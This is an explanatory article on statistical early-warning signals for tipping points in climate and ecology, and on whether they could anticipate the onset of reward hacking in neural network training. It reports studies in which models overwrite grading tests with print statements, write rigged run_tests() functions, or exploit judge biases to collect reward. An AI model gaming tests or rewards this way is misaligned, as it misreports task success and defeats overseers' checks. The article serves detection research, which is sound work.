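# Early-warning signals for tipping points, applied to neural network training and the onset of reward hacking

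## What is a tipping point, and what counts as one in training?

A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a change in a system reinforces itself, so that a small extra push produces a large and often lasting shift. Early-warning signals are statistical signs that such a threshold is near. Climate scientists and ecologists look for them in a system's fluctuations. As some tipping points approach, the system recovers more slowly from small disturbances, its fluctuations grow, and successive measurements become more strongly correlated.

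A model in training can improve for hundreds of steps and then abruptly start reward hacking, which means collecting reward through a trick that does nothing for the task. If early-warning signals for tipping points also worked in training, an engineer could stop a run before that happened. Whether they work depends on what kind of change the start of reward hacking is, and describing that change precisely requires some terms from both machine learning and the study of tipping points.

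### States, bifurcations and three ways to tip

The state of a system is the quantity or quantities that describe its present condition, such as the angle of a chair or the volume of an ice sheet. A state is stable if the system returns to it after a small disturbance. *Key concepts* (Lenton, Abrams and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone pushing back on a chair. The chair drops back upright if the push is slight, but a hard push lands it on the floor, which is also a stable state. The balance point between these two states is unstable, because the slightest nudge there sends the chair one way or the other.

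In the chair example the two stable states stay where they are. Often, though, some outside condition slowly alters how stable the current state is, and that condition is called a control parameter. For the Greenland ice sheet it is global temperature. As the surface of the ice melts it sinks to lower, warmer altitudes, where it melts faster. Beyond some level of warming no stable state remains near the present size, and the sheet shrinks even if the warming stops. Armstrong McKay, Buxton and colleagues (2025), in *Status of Earth system tipping points*, put that level somewhere between 0.8 and 3.4°C above pre-industrial temperatures, and expect the collapse to take one to ten thousand years. (So "abrupt" here means fast compared with the growth of an ice sheet, not fast for a human observer.)

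The value of the control parameter at which a stable state disappears or loses its stability is a bifurcation. A one-line equation is enough to produce one. Let the state x change at the rate

dx/dt = x² − μ,

where μ is the control parameter. While μ is positive, x can rest at two places: −√μ, which is stable, and +√μ, which is unstable and plays the part of the chair's balance point. Lower μ and the two move towards each other. At μ = 0 they meet, and below zero neither exists, so x runs away from wherever it was. Nothing about the change in μ is sudden; the jump comes from the disappearance of the place where x used to rest.

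In *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems*, Abrams, Pereira and colleagues (2026) count a sharp change as a tipping point only if it has all three of these properties: feedback that amplifies change, a threshold, and persistence, meaning that the change is hard to reverse. They express the feedback as a gain g, where a deviation Δx becomes g × Δx one time step later. Deviations die out if g is below 1 and grow on their own if g is above 1. Casual uses of the term tend to leave out persistence. The loss of Greenland's ice is persistent because the ice would not grow back at the temperature that melted it.

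A system can leave a stable state in more than one way. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) gives the standard classification. In bifurcation-induced tipping, the case just described, a control parameter drifts until the stable state disappears.

In a noise-induced transition, random fluctuations push the system out of a state that is still stable. Lenton and colleagues give the example of a single summer heatwave that melts enough of the Greenland ice to take it past the point where it could recover, which an ordinary summer would not have done.

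In rate-induced tipping, the stable state persists but moves too fast for the system to keep up, so the system can tip without noise or a bifurcation. Ashwin and colleagues work this out for a simple linear model. In the one-dimensional case, the system closes the gap to its stable state at a rate k times the size of the gap, while the stable state moves away at a steady speed r. The gap then settles at r/k. If the system escapes once the gap exceeds R, it keeps up only as long as r is smaller than k × R. The same total change in conditions can therefore tip the system when it happens quickly but not when it happens slowly. Lenton and colleagues give the example of power blackouts, where demand rises faster than grid controllers can switch on supply.

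Real cases combine these mechanisms. When a system drifts towards a bifurcation, noise usually pushes it out of its current state slightly before it gets there. The distinction still matters for prediction, because the usual early-warning signals detect a gradual loss of stability. The Global Tipping Points Report (2023) describes the system as a ball in a valley whose sides flatten, so that the ball takes longer to roll back after each disturbance. A noise-induced transition can happen without any flattening, so these signals may not appear before it.

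### What happens in a training run

A neural network is a function with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on some data. In each training step, stochastic gradient descent takes a small random batch of the data, computes which direction to move the weights to lower the loss on that batch, and moves them a little that way. The size of the move depends on a setting called the learning rate. Because each batch is a random sample, the path of the weights is noisy even when its general direction is steady.

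In reinforcement learning, the network learns by trial and error instead of from fixed examples. The network, now called a policy, receives a prompt or a situation and produces attempts, known as rollouts. A reward function scores each rollout, and the update makes high-scoring rollouts more probable. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method used in much recent work on language models, the policy produces a group of rollouts for the same prompt, often 16 or more. The update uses (R − mean)/(standard deviation), where R is the rollout's reward and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards, so it favors rollouts that score above the group's mean. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that because the policy learns from its own samples, the data shift whenever the policy does.

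Training maximises a proxy reward, a score that designers can feasibly compute at every step, rather than the true reward they want. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) shows how the two can differ in its coding experiments. A program earned 0.5 points for compiling and 3 more for passing either the real tests or a weaker check that contained a loophole. In one version, the model was told that a function called run_tests() would evaluate its solution but was not shown the function, and the loophole check ran whatever function of that name the model had written. A correct program and a wrong program with a rigged test function therefore both earned 3.5 points, so the training update did not distinguish between them.

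For open-ended tasks, where another language model acts as judge, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the proxy reward as a sum:

judge's score = true reward + bias + noise.

The bias term collects everything the judge favours for bad reasons, such as flattery, length or certain words. In their definition, reward hacking is happening when the average bias term rises while the average true reward stays flat or falls. Researchers usually cannot apply this definition directly to an ordinary run, because they cannot observe the true reward. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by planting a known bias in the judge.

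### Where the talk of phase transitions comes from

Descriptions of reward hacking as a sudden transition go back to Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They built nine faulty proxy rewards across four simulated environments: road traffic, a city's response to COVID, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents of differing capability on each proxy and scored them on the true reward. They varied capability mostly by changing the number of weights in the network, over a range of two to four orders of magnitude. As robustness checks, they also varied the number of training steps, the precision of the agent's actions and the quality of its observations.

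More capable agents often scored higher on the proxy reward and lower on the true reward, which measures what the designers wanted. The true reward fell for five of the nine proxies. For four of those five, it fell sharply at some agent size, and the agents' behaviour visibly changed. Pan and colleagues called these four cases phase transitions.

Their best-known case is a highway where cars join from an on-ramp. The designers want short commutes, but the proxy rewards high average speed. Small networks let their car merge, which slows the traffic slightly. Above a certain size, the networks hold the car on the ramp. The many cars on the highway no longer have to brake, so average speed rises, but the average commute also gets longer because the passengers on the ramp never arrive. In most of the environments, proxy and true reward were strongly and positively correlated, and hacking still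 occurred. The highway case was the one exception, with a negative correlation, so it is a somewhat extreme illustration.

Pan and colleagues saw little warning before these shifts, so they proposed an anomaly-detection task, Polynomaly. A detector receives one trusted policy of moderate quality and must label other policies as acceptable or problematic without seeing the true reward. For the highway proxy there were 23 policies, 7 of them problematic, and the trusted policy was a network with one hidden layer of four units. The three baseline detectors measured how much a policy's choice of actions differed from the trusted policy's. They scored 52.7%, 55.4% and 71.4%, where the score is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen problematic policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one, and chance is 50%. Each detector fell below 60% on at least one of the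 five subtasks, and none was best on all five.

These results don't show that reward hacking arrives at a tipping point during training. The sharp changes are plotted against network size, and each point is a separate agent with its own training run. Pan and colleagues' plot is closer to a bifurcation diagram, which shows where a system comes to rest for each value of a control parameter. An early-warning signal needs a series of measurements over time from one system while its stability changes. No network in the experiment grew during its run, so no run passed through the transition by increasing in size. The design can't reveal persistence either, because each agent started afresh and none had to return to an earlier state.

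Only one experiment in the study varied training time. On Riverraid, with a proxy that penalised jerky movement too little, true reward rose with the proxy at first, then declined as training continued. This is the relevant kind of change, but the study does not list that proxy among the four with phase transitions. Polynomaly has no time axis. Its task is to classify finished policies, and it excludes every policy whose label was ambiguous. The excluded policies may well include those nearest the threshold, which are the ones an early-warning signal would need to detect.

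### Three events that share the name "onset"

The onset of reward hacking in a single run is the training step at which the hacking first passes a stated threshold. Researchers have used "onset" for at least three different events, which can occur far apart.

One possible definition of onset is the first appearance of the exploit. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) gave two small language models permission to overwrite the tests that graded their code, without suggesting that they do so. The models tried it in a large share of rollouts from the first step. Most of these attempts failed because the rewritten tests contained checks that the model's own program could not pass. Between roughly steps 10 and 25, the attempts became less common and the models tried to solve the problems honestly, with little success. After about step 25, the models returned to rewriting the tests, but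 now successfully, using print statements in place of checks, and this behavior dominated the rest of training. The pattern held across five random seeds for both models. Under this definition, onset in these runs is the first step. For rarer exploits, when the first appearance is recorded also depends on how many rollouts the policy produces and how many of them anyone inspects.

The exploit's takeover of the policy is a different event. Deng and colleagues define onset as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts hack, and they recorded it over 325 runs. Onset varies a good deal even between runs of the same recipe. When they used the median onset of five runs to predict the median of five more runs of that recipe, the error averaged 23.5%. For runs that never reach the threshold, they set onset at the last step. This is convenient for scoring predictions, but anyone calculating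 a false-alarm rate has to separate those runs out, because they are the runs in which an alarm would be false.

An exploit first appears some time before it takes over, so what counts as a warning depends on which of the two events it is meant to precede. An alarm that sounds when a tenth of rollouts are hacking comes before the takeover but after the first appearance. Anyone who can already recognise the exploit could get the same warning by counting hacked rollouts.

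Onset can also mean the point where true reward starts to fall. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, using a weaker judge's scores as the proxy reward. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge graded the model's answers on a separate benchmark as a stand-in for true reward. Both scores rose at first. Around step 240, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the weaker judge's score kept rising to 72%. A peak like this can be recognised only after the decline has begun. The stronger judge can also make mistakes. Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias in either judge could not make one score fall while the other rises, but they concede that this test cannot rule out errors that change along with the policy.

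True reward may never fall, even under a faulty proxy. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest example: a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant has the wrong values everywhere but ranks every answer correctly, so selecting answers by it does no harm. The same paper cites work in which true reward rises throughout, falls from the start, or falls and then recovers, depending on how the proxy's errors relate to the behaviour that optimisation favours. If onset is defined by a peak in true reward, some of these cases have no onset.

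Because Wang and colleagues had planted the bias themselves, they could track both the gap between proxy and clean reward and the share of high-scoring answers that used the shortcut. They dated onset to the first step at which both measurements passed a threshold. Since any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, they tried twelve pairs and took the most common onset step. Across the six settings in which hacking occurred, onset ranged from step 68 to step 478. In most settings, the choice of thresholds changed the onset by a few dozen steps at most. But for a bias towards a particular output format, which the model picked up slowly, onset ranged from step 301 to step 443 depending on the thresholds. An alarm at step 350 of that run could therefore have been anywhere from 49 steps late to 93 steps early.

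## Why do variance and autocorrelation rise before some tipping points?

The usual early-warning signals are all indirect estimates of a system's recovery rate, which is how fast it returns to its stable state after a small disturbance. Critical slowing down is when this rate falls towards zero as the system approaches a bifurcation. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) credits Wissel (1984) with proving that this happens in every continuous model approaching a fold bifurcation, where a stable and an unstable state meet and vanish.

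The most direct way to measure the recovery rate is to disturb the system slightly and time its return. This is impossible for past climates and impractical for most ecosystems. But natural events constantly disturb these systems, and the size and persistence of the resulting fluctuations depend on the recovery rate.

### From the recovery rate to the two signals

Suppose the state X changes at a rate f(X) and has a stable state X*, where f(X*) = 0. Let x = X − X* be the distance from that state. Close to X*, the curve f is almost a straight line, so f(X) is roughly the slope of f at X* times x. At a stable state the slope is negative, because a system that has drifted too high has to come back down. Calling the slope −λ gives

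dx/dt = −λx.

A disturbance therefore decays as exp(−λt), and after a time 1/λ about 37% of it remains. So λ is the recovery rate. (If the system is a ball in a valley, λ is the curvature of the valley floor.) Random disturbances add a second term:

dx = −λx dt + σ dW.

Here dW is a random kick with mean zero and variance dt, independent of all earlier kicks, and σ sets the strength of the kicks. *Conditions for Skilful Spatial and Temporal Tipping Point Early Warning Signals* (Clarke, Huntingford and colleagues, 2026) derives both signals from an equation of this form.

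For the autocorrelation, suppose someone measures x at intervals of Δt. Between two measurements, the old deviation shrinks to exp(−λΔt) times its size, and the kicks in between add something unrelated to it:

x(t + Δt) = exp(−λΔt) × x(t) + new noise.

The factor exp(−λΔt) is therefore the correlation between successive measurements, which is the lag-1 autocorrelation.

The variance v settles where two effects balance. In a short time dt, recovery shrinks x by a factor of 1 − λdt, which reduces v by 2λv dt. The kicks meanwhile add σ² dt. The two cancel when 2λv = σ², so

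variance = σ²/(2λ).

As λ falls to zero, the autocorrelation rises to 1 and the variance grows without limit. Both happen because a system that recovers slowly still carries the effects of old kicks when new ones arrive. Scheffer and colleagues show this in a simulated population under harvesting. Far from the threshold, the fluctuations had a standard deviation of 0.016 and a correlation of 0.76 between successive states. Near the threshold, they were 0.091 and 0.90.

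### The fold bifurcation in numbers

The equation dx/dt = μ − x² has a fold bifurcation at μ = 0. It is the mirror image of dx/dt = x² − μ, so the stable state is now +√μ and the unstable one −√μ. The slope of μ − x² is −2x, which equals −2√μ at the stable state. Hence λ = 2√μ. With measurements one time unit apart and σ = 0.02, the formulas give:

| μ | Recovery rate λ | Recovery time 1/λ | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Variance |
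|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.0001 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.0002 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 0.67 | 0.0005 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 5 | 0.82 | 0.001 |

Much of the increase in variance comes late. Lowering μ from 1 to 0.25 covers three quarters of the way to the bifurcation but only doubles the variance. At μ = 0.0025, the unstable state is only 0.1 away from the stable one, little more than two standard deviations of the fluctuations. Noise would probably push the system past the unstable state before μ reached zero, so the last part of the increase couldn't all serve as a warning.

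The autocorrelation also depends on the measurement interval. At intervals of 10 time units, it would rise only from almost 0 to 0.14 over the same range of μ, because most disturbances die out between measurements. At intervals of 0.01, it would rise from 0.98 to 0.998, a change that is easy to miss. A high autocorrelation therefore means little by itself, so analysts look for an upward trend.

### Why variance alone is weaker evidence

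The variance σ²/(2λ) depends on the noise strength σ as well as the recovery rate λ, but the autocorrelation exp(−λΔt) doesn't depend on σ. If σ doubles while λ stays the same, the variance quadruples and the autocorrelation doesn't change. A rise in variance alone may therefore mean only that the noise has become stronger.

Ditlevsen and Johnsen (2010), in *Tipping points*, turn this into a test. Dividing the variance by the recovery time 1/λ gives σ²/2, which stays constant if the noise level does. In the table above, the ratio is 0.0002 in every row. Ditlevsen and Johnsen conclude that a rise in only one signal can't count as a sign of an approaching bifurcation. For the variance to stay flat while λ fell, σ² would have to fall in exact proportion, which they consider implausible fine-tuning. They are criticizing earlier work that accepted rising autocorrelation by itself.

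That rule is too strict where the noise may have changed. In *Early warning of climate tipping points from critical slowing down*, Lenton, Livina and colleagues (2012) point out that variance can fall or rise before a bifurcation when noise acts on a system's internal processes. They also note that variance and autocorrelation rise in proportion near a fold, so they are not independent signals. A joint rise is still useful because it rules out one specific false alarm, stronger noise.

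It doesn't exclude all of them. Suppose a system's lag-1 autocorrelation is 0.5 under independent kicks. If the kicks become correlated, with the same variance but a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.5, the system's autocorrelation rises to 0.8 and its variance rises by two thirds, even though its recovery rate hasn't changed. Even a real fall in λ need not continue to zero. Le Penru, Bury and colleagues (2025), in *Prospects for Acoustically Monitoring Ecosystem Tipping Points*, stress that slowing down can occur without a tipping point, and advise first finding out whether the system has another state to tip into.

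### Estimating the signals from a series

The usual procedure goes back to *Slowing down as an early warning signal for abrupt climate change* (2008), in which Dakos, Scheffer and colleagues applied it to records of eight ancient climate shifts. They used equally spaced measurements and ended each record before the shift, because points from the shift are strongly correlated and would bias the result.

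The next step is to remove the trend. Dakos and colleagues smoothed the record with a Gaussian kernel, which replaces each value with an average of its neighbours that gives distant ones less weight. The bandwidth determines how far the average reaches. Subtracting the smooth curve leaves the fluctuations, or residuals.

They then estimated the variance and lag-1 autocorrelation of the residuals in a sliding window half the length of the series, moving it one point at a time from start to end. To estimate the autocorrelation, they fitted an AR(1) model, which predicts each value as a constant times the previous one. The fitted constant is the lag-1 autocorrelation.

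Kendall's tau measures whether the resulting series of estimates trends upwards. It is the share of all pairs of windows in which the later estimate is higher, minus the share in which it is lower. Tau ranges from 1, when the estimates rise at every step, to −1, when they fall at every step.

Large values of tau are easy to get by chance. Neighbouring windows share all but one of their points, so the estimates drift smoothly up or down even when nothing is changing. In a series of 970 points with a window of 485, only the first and last windows have no points in common. The hundreds of estimates in between make the trend look much better supported than it is.

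The last step is therefore to compare the trend with those in surrogate series, artificial data that resemble the residuals but have no built-in trend in stability. For each record, Dakos and colleagues made 1,000 surrogates with each of three methods: drawing values from the residuals at random, keeping the strength of each frequency while scrambling the phases, and simulating an AR(1) model with constant parameters. The share of surrogates with a tau at least as high as the real one estimates how often chance would produce such a trend.

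Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues (2012) demonstrate the steps on a simulated resource under grazing in *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series*. They raised the grazing rate steadily over 1,000 time steps, and the resource collapsed at about step 970. With a window of 485 points and a bandwidth of 10% of the series, tau for the autocorrelation was 0.944, which at most one surrogate in a thousand would match. The rise in standard deviation was less convincing, with a 0.073 probability of arising by chance. This was a clean simulation of a system known to be approaching a fold, so results from real data should be weaker.

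Tau also has problems that surrogates don't fix. Masuda (2026), in *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone*, notes that tau doesn't estimate how far away the bifurcation is, and that steadily growing noise can push it close to 1. Masuda's alternative uses the shape of the rise in variance. Near a fold, the variance grows in proportion to 1/√μ, a curve that steepens, while an ordinary trend may be closer to a straight line. The method fits both the curve and a straight line to the variance as the control parameter changes, and raises an alarm when the curve fits clearly better three times in a row.

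In 100 simulated approaches to a fold, the alarm sounded before the bifurcation every time. Its estimates of where the bifurcation would occur were less accurate. In one run, the alarm at a control parameter of 2.70 gave an estimate of 3.19, against a true value of 3.08, but the earliest alarms gave estimates that were far too low. The method also requires the value of the control parameter, which a plain time series doesn't include.

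### How the analysis can create a false rise

A trend left in the data also raises both variance and autocorrelation. If the values in a window drift upwards, the early ones lie mostly below the window's average and the late ones mostly above it, so neighbouring values resemble each other. For example, if uncorrelated noise has a standard deviation of 1, adding a straight-line drift that totals 3 across the window raises the variance from 1 to 1.75 and the autocorrelation from 0 to about 0.43. A series that is flat at first and drifts later will therefore show both signals rising together, even without any critical slowing down.

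Lenton and colleagues found an example of a trend in the data raising autocorrelation in a climate model, GENIE-2, in which fresh water gradually shuts down the Atlantic's overturning circulation. The circulation weakened distinctly around year 4000, well before it collapsed after about 5,300 years. When the trend was left in, or only a straight line was subtracted within each window, the autocorrelation jumped at that same point. Critical slowing down was also present, but the jump came from the trend.

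Removing too much is just as harmful, because with a narrow bandwidth the smooth curve follows the slow fluctuations the analyst wants to measure, and subtracting it deletes them. In the grazing simulation, narrow bandwidths made the trend in standard deviation negative, although the system was approaching a fold. In GENIE-2, they left mostly fast, weather-driven variability, and the trend in autocorrelation could be positive or negative. Averaging the data over five-year blocks removed the fast variability and produced a consistent rise in autocorrelation.

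Choosing the window length involves a similar compromise. An autocorrelation of 0.5 estimated from 25 points has a standard error of about 0.17, which is most of the difference between the first two rows of the table above. With 400 points the standard error is about 0.04, but the window may mix periods in which the system recovered at quite different rates, and the first estimate arrives only after 400 measurements.

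Lenton and colleagues found that the trend in autocorrelation for a 132-point Greenland ice-core record could be positive or negative, depending on the window and bandwidth they used. They recommend repeating the analysis over a range of both, such as windows from 25% to 75% of the record. A trend that appears at only a few settings is weak evidence, particularly if the analyst chose those settings after seeing the data.

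### What the derivation assumes

The two formulas hold only under four conditions.

1. The system sits near a stable state. The straight-line approximation of f is accurate only there, and the variance formula also assumes that the fluctuations have had time to settle. A system that is still travelling towards its stable state, or that has none, still yields an autocorrelation and a variance, but these no longer measure a recovery rate.

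2. Conditions change slowly relative to recovery. Clarke and colleagues express this as the system's response time divided by the time over which conditions change, which should be well below 1. Taking 50 years for present climate change, they estimate 1 to 4 for the Amazon rainforest and 20 to 300 for the Greenland ice sheet. They suggest comparing many places at one moment instead of following one place over time. In their simulations this gave reliable warning even under fast change, provided that neighbouring places influenced each other only weakly.

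The condition becomes harder to meet near a bifurcation because recovery slows while the stable state moves faster. If μ in the fold equation falls by 0.001 per time unit, the system trails its stable state by 0.00025 at μ = 1 but by 0.025 at μ = 0.01, nearly as much as the standard deviation of its fluctuations. Marconi, Alfaro-Bittner and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Slowing Down in a Real Physical System*, observed the effect of such a lag in a laser, which starts to emit light when the power supplied to it passes a threshold. When they raised the power quickly, recovery was slowest only after the power had passed the threshold, too late to warn of it.

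3. Noise is small and steady. Large kicks carry the system out of the region where the straight-line approximation holds, or out of the stable state altogether, well before the bifurcation. Kicks that change in strength or become more correlated alter the signals while λ stays the same. Measurement error matters too: as Scheffer and colleagues note, it lowers the autocorrelation, so an instrument that becomes more precise can produce a rise.

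4. The measured variable includes the direction that is weakening. A system with many variables has many directions in which it can be disturbed, each with its own recovery rate, and at a typical fold only one of those rates falls to zero. In the laser, below the threshold, recovery slows for the light but not for the store of excited atoms that feeds it. An earlier attempt to measure the slowing had failed because it disturbed the power supply, which moves only the atoms. Marconi and colleagues disturbed the light directly and found it.

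A variable that depends only slightly on the weakening direction may show almost no warning signal. If that direction supplies 1% of the variable's variance at the start, a tenfold increase in the direction's variance raises the total by just 9%, which could easily go undetected in a window of ordinary length.

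## How reliable have these signals been in climate and ecology?

Variance and autocorrelation have risen before some large shifts in ecosystems and in the ancient climate. But they often also rise when no shift follows, so they do worse as warning signals in tests that include such cases.

### A lake tipped on purpose

The best field evidence comes from a shift that researchers caused themselves. In *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011) studied two neighbouring lakes, one dominated by small plankton-eating fish and the other by largemouth bass, which eat small fish. The team gradually added bass to the first lake to make its food web resemble its neighbour's, and left the second lake alone as a reference.

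The first lake had 39 adult bass at the start. The team added 12 in July 2008, 15 in June 2009 and another 15 in July 2009. The bass bred, and by late August 2009 there were about 1,280 young bass. A year later, the two lakes had similar numbers of small fish and similar amounts of animal plankton and algae.

The warning signals came from daily measurements of chlorophyll, which tracks the amount of algae, over 28-day windows. In the lake with added bass, the variance of chlorophyll was high for most of 2009 and early 2010. Lag-1 autocorrelation was close to 1 from about the end of June to early August 2009, and again until late July 2010. The first clear signal therefore came more than a year before the two food webs converged.

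That lead time is measured to the end of the transition, not its beginning. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that the signals appeared while the food web was already reorganising, and they did not test whether removing the bass at that point would have reversed the change. They also designed the experiment to make the signals easier to detect, by applying the pressure slowly and sampling often. Twenty-eight daily values give only a rough estimate of autocorrelation, so the argument depends heavily on comparison with the reference lake, which had the same weather and showed no comparable change. Carpenter cautions in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Scientists detect early warning signal for ecosystem collapse* that the method needs intense and continuous monitoring.

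### Ancient climate shifts

Dakos and colleagues found rising autocorrelation before all eight ancient climate shifts they studied. If rises and falls were equally likely and the records were independent, the chance of this would be 1 in 256. But every record ended in a shift, so they can't show how often autocorrelation rises when no shift follows.

Some of the eight results are also more robust than others. Lenton and colleagues reanalysed three of these records with a range of settings and two methods, the usual autocorrelation and detrended fluctuation analysis (DFA), which measures how fluctuations grow with the length of time considered. They found robust slowing before the abrupt warming that ended the Younger Dryas, a cold period, about 11,700 years ago. The trend in the Greenland ice-core record that ends at an earlier warming changed sign depending on the window and bandwidth.

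Even a robust trend doesn't show when a shift will happen. In *'Calm before storm' may foreshadow climatic tipping point* (2008), Scheffer, one of Dakos's co-authors, explains that the ancient climate kept slowing up to each shift, but that in practice it is hard to tell how close the critical point is. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (2008) added that the method could hardly be used to assess today's climate as a whole, because human influence is too rapid for long enough records to build up.

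### Lakes that did not tip

O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, tested the signals on plankton records from nine lakes around the world. They first identified which lakes had gone through a critical transition. This required an abrupt shift in the plankton both over time and in relation to environmental conditions, values that fell into two clusters, and signs that the system followed a different path on the way back. Plant plankton met these criteria in two lakes and animal plankton in two others. Several other lakes had changed abruptly but did not meet all the criteria.

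This left 44 series that led up to a critical transition and 242 that did not. For each warning method, O'Brien and colleagues chose the way of removing trends and seasonal patterns that worked best on the lakes with transitions, so the results should overstate how well the signals work. Even so, the standard sliding-window method classified only 29% of yearly series correctly, with a 95% credible interval of 14% to 51%. The best method combined data on several kinds of plankton and used a window that grew instead of sliding. It classified 71% of yearly series and 59% of monthly series correctly, but both credible intervals included 50%, the rate expected by chance.

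Short records explain part of this. The series covered a median of 17 years, so a yearly series typically had about 17 points. O'Brien and colleagues also treated each genus of plankton as a sign of what the whole lake would do, although only some genera may slow down before a transition. But these records are among the longer ones available in ecology, and a manager who doesn't know which genus to watch would have the same problem.

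### Honey bee hives

Other researchers had proposed using hive temperature to spot honey bee colonies at risk of collapse. Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues tested this in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026), using temperatures recorded every 20 minutes in ten hives in northern Italy from August to November 2018. The five colonies treated against a parasitic mite all survived, while four of the five untreated colonies collapsed.

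The analysis used only data available up to each date, as a beekeeper would have to. Proverbio and colleagues scored each signal by its AUC, which measures how well the signal separates the two groups (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

| Signal | AUC, daily averages | AUC, 20-minute data |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Lag-1 autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Falling mean temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

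Variance and autocorrelation rose in many of the colonies that collapsed, but also in healthy ones. Mean temperature, which doesn't depend on tipping-point theory, was a slightly better warning sign.

Proverbio and colleagues then built an alarm from the mean temperature. It sounded when the downward trend stayed beyond a threshold for at least five days, and they picked the threshold that best separated the two groups. Going by their alarm dates, it sounded in two of the four colonies that collapsed with daily averages, and in all four with 20-minute data. It also sounded falsely in all six colonies that survived, with both kinds of data. Timing didn't separate the groups cleanly either. In the 20-minute data, the alarm sounded on 15 September in one colony that survived and on 23 October in one that collapsed.

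These rates are very imprecise because there were only four collapses. The mites and the collapses also nearly coincided, so the test can't fully distinguish a warning of collapse from a sign of infestation. Since nobody knows exactly when the colonies died, there are no reliable lead times.

In the standard models of a bee colony, rising mortality does lead to a transcritical bifurcation with critical slowing down, so the failure does not mean that the theory was wrong about bees. The healthy state shrinks smoothly until it meets the empty one and the two exchange stability, which may be why the mean was the better guide. When Proverbio and colleagues simulated such a colony, the signals became statistically significant only after about 1,600 days of data, and a single year was never enough for a lasting signal.

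### Arctic sea ice

Satellite data suggest that the yearly cycle of Arctic sea ice grew abruptly larger in 2007. *A recent tipping point in the Arctic sea-ice cover* (2012) treats this as a possible bifurcation and looks for slowing beforehand. The indicators rose around 1996, when the ice cover was unusually large, then declined towards 2007 and jumped only after the ice had retreated. The one exception was a rise in the DFA indicator for ice extent. Someone relying on the indicators would probably have expected a transition about a decade too early. But the hypothesised bifurcation would have created a new state without destroying the old one, so the usual theory doesn't clearly predict a warning.

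Sea ice can also disappear abruptly without a tipping point. *Trends in sea-ice variability on the way to an ice-free Arctic* (2016) describes a model in which winter ice can vanish suddenly once the ocean no longer cools to its freezing point. Because no self-reinforcing feedback drives that loss, the ice returns if the ocean cools again.

False alarms are possible here because open water stores much more heat than a thin layer of ice, so it takes longer to recover from an unusually warm or cold year. As the ice-free season lengthens, autocorrelation can rise whether the remaining ice will disappear gradually or all at once. The system is slowing down because its heat capacity is growing, not because its stable state is weakening.

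### Classifiers trained on simulated tipping points

In 2021, Bury and colleagues trained a neural network classifier to give early warnings, using simulated series, some of which approached bifurcations of several types. Different systems behave alike near the same type of bifurcation, so a network might learn patterns from simulations that also occur in nature. In their own tests, the classifier outperformed variance and autocorrelation.

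O'Brien and colleagues tried a similar classifier, EWSNet, on their lake data. They used two versions, one trained on rescaled data and the other on data that had not been rescaled.

| Version of EWSNet | Transitions detected, monthly / yearly | Non-transitions recognised, monthly / yearly |
|---|---|---|
| Without rescaling | 92% / 88% | 20% / 6% |
| With rescaling | 12% / 8% | 77% / 97% |

The first version raised an alarm for most series, while the second raised almost none. At its monthly rates, the first version would raise about 40 correct alarms and 194 false ones in a collection with the study's mix of 44 series that led to a transition and 242 that did not. About 17% of its alarms would be correct. Since 15% of all the series led to a transition, an alarm would add almost no information.

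This was a harsh test of EWSNet. Its developers recommend fine-tuning it on data that resemble the target system, but O'Brien and colleagues deliberately did not, partly because suitable training data were hard to generate for each lake. They also question how much a classifier can add when someone already has a model of the system good enough to generate its training data. Fine-tuning may be difficult for other systems too. Proverbio and colleagues point out that training simulations often assume well-behaved noise, whereas the noise in hive temperatures is strongly correlated and has sharp peaks.

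### The dispute over the Atlantic circulation

The Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation carries warm, salty water north, where it cools and sinks. The salt helps the water sink, so a weaker circulation, which brings less salt, may weaken further. Fresh water from rain or melting ice can start the weakening. Simple models of this feedback have a tipping point, and some newer complex models show a collapse within the next two centuries.

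In 2021, Niklas Boers reported signs of critical slowing down in temperature and salinity records linked to the Atlantic overturning circulation. In 2023, Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen fitted a model of an approaching fold bifurcation to sea-surface temperatures and estimated that the circulation would collapse around the middle of this century, with a 95% range of 2025 to 2095.

One objection is that variance and autocorrelation can rise simply because real measurements become more common, as *Ambiguity of early warning signals for climate tipping points* (Rietkerk, Skiba and colleagues, 2025) explains. In a widely used ocean dataset, grid cells without measurements are filled with the 1971–2000 average, and early decades have more of these cells. Measurement methods also changed, for instance from buckets to more accurate buoys.

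Better data would not settle whether a tipping point exists. Rietkerk and colleagues ran a simple model of the circulation twice, slowly adding fresh water each time. The circulation tipped when the salt feedback was strong, but declined smoothly and reversibly when it was weak. Variance and autocorrelation rose significantly in both runs, as did Boers's version of the recovery rate, which corrects for correlated noise. Boers's correction addresses the objection that the noise may have changed, but it does not show whether the circulation will tip or decline smoothly.

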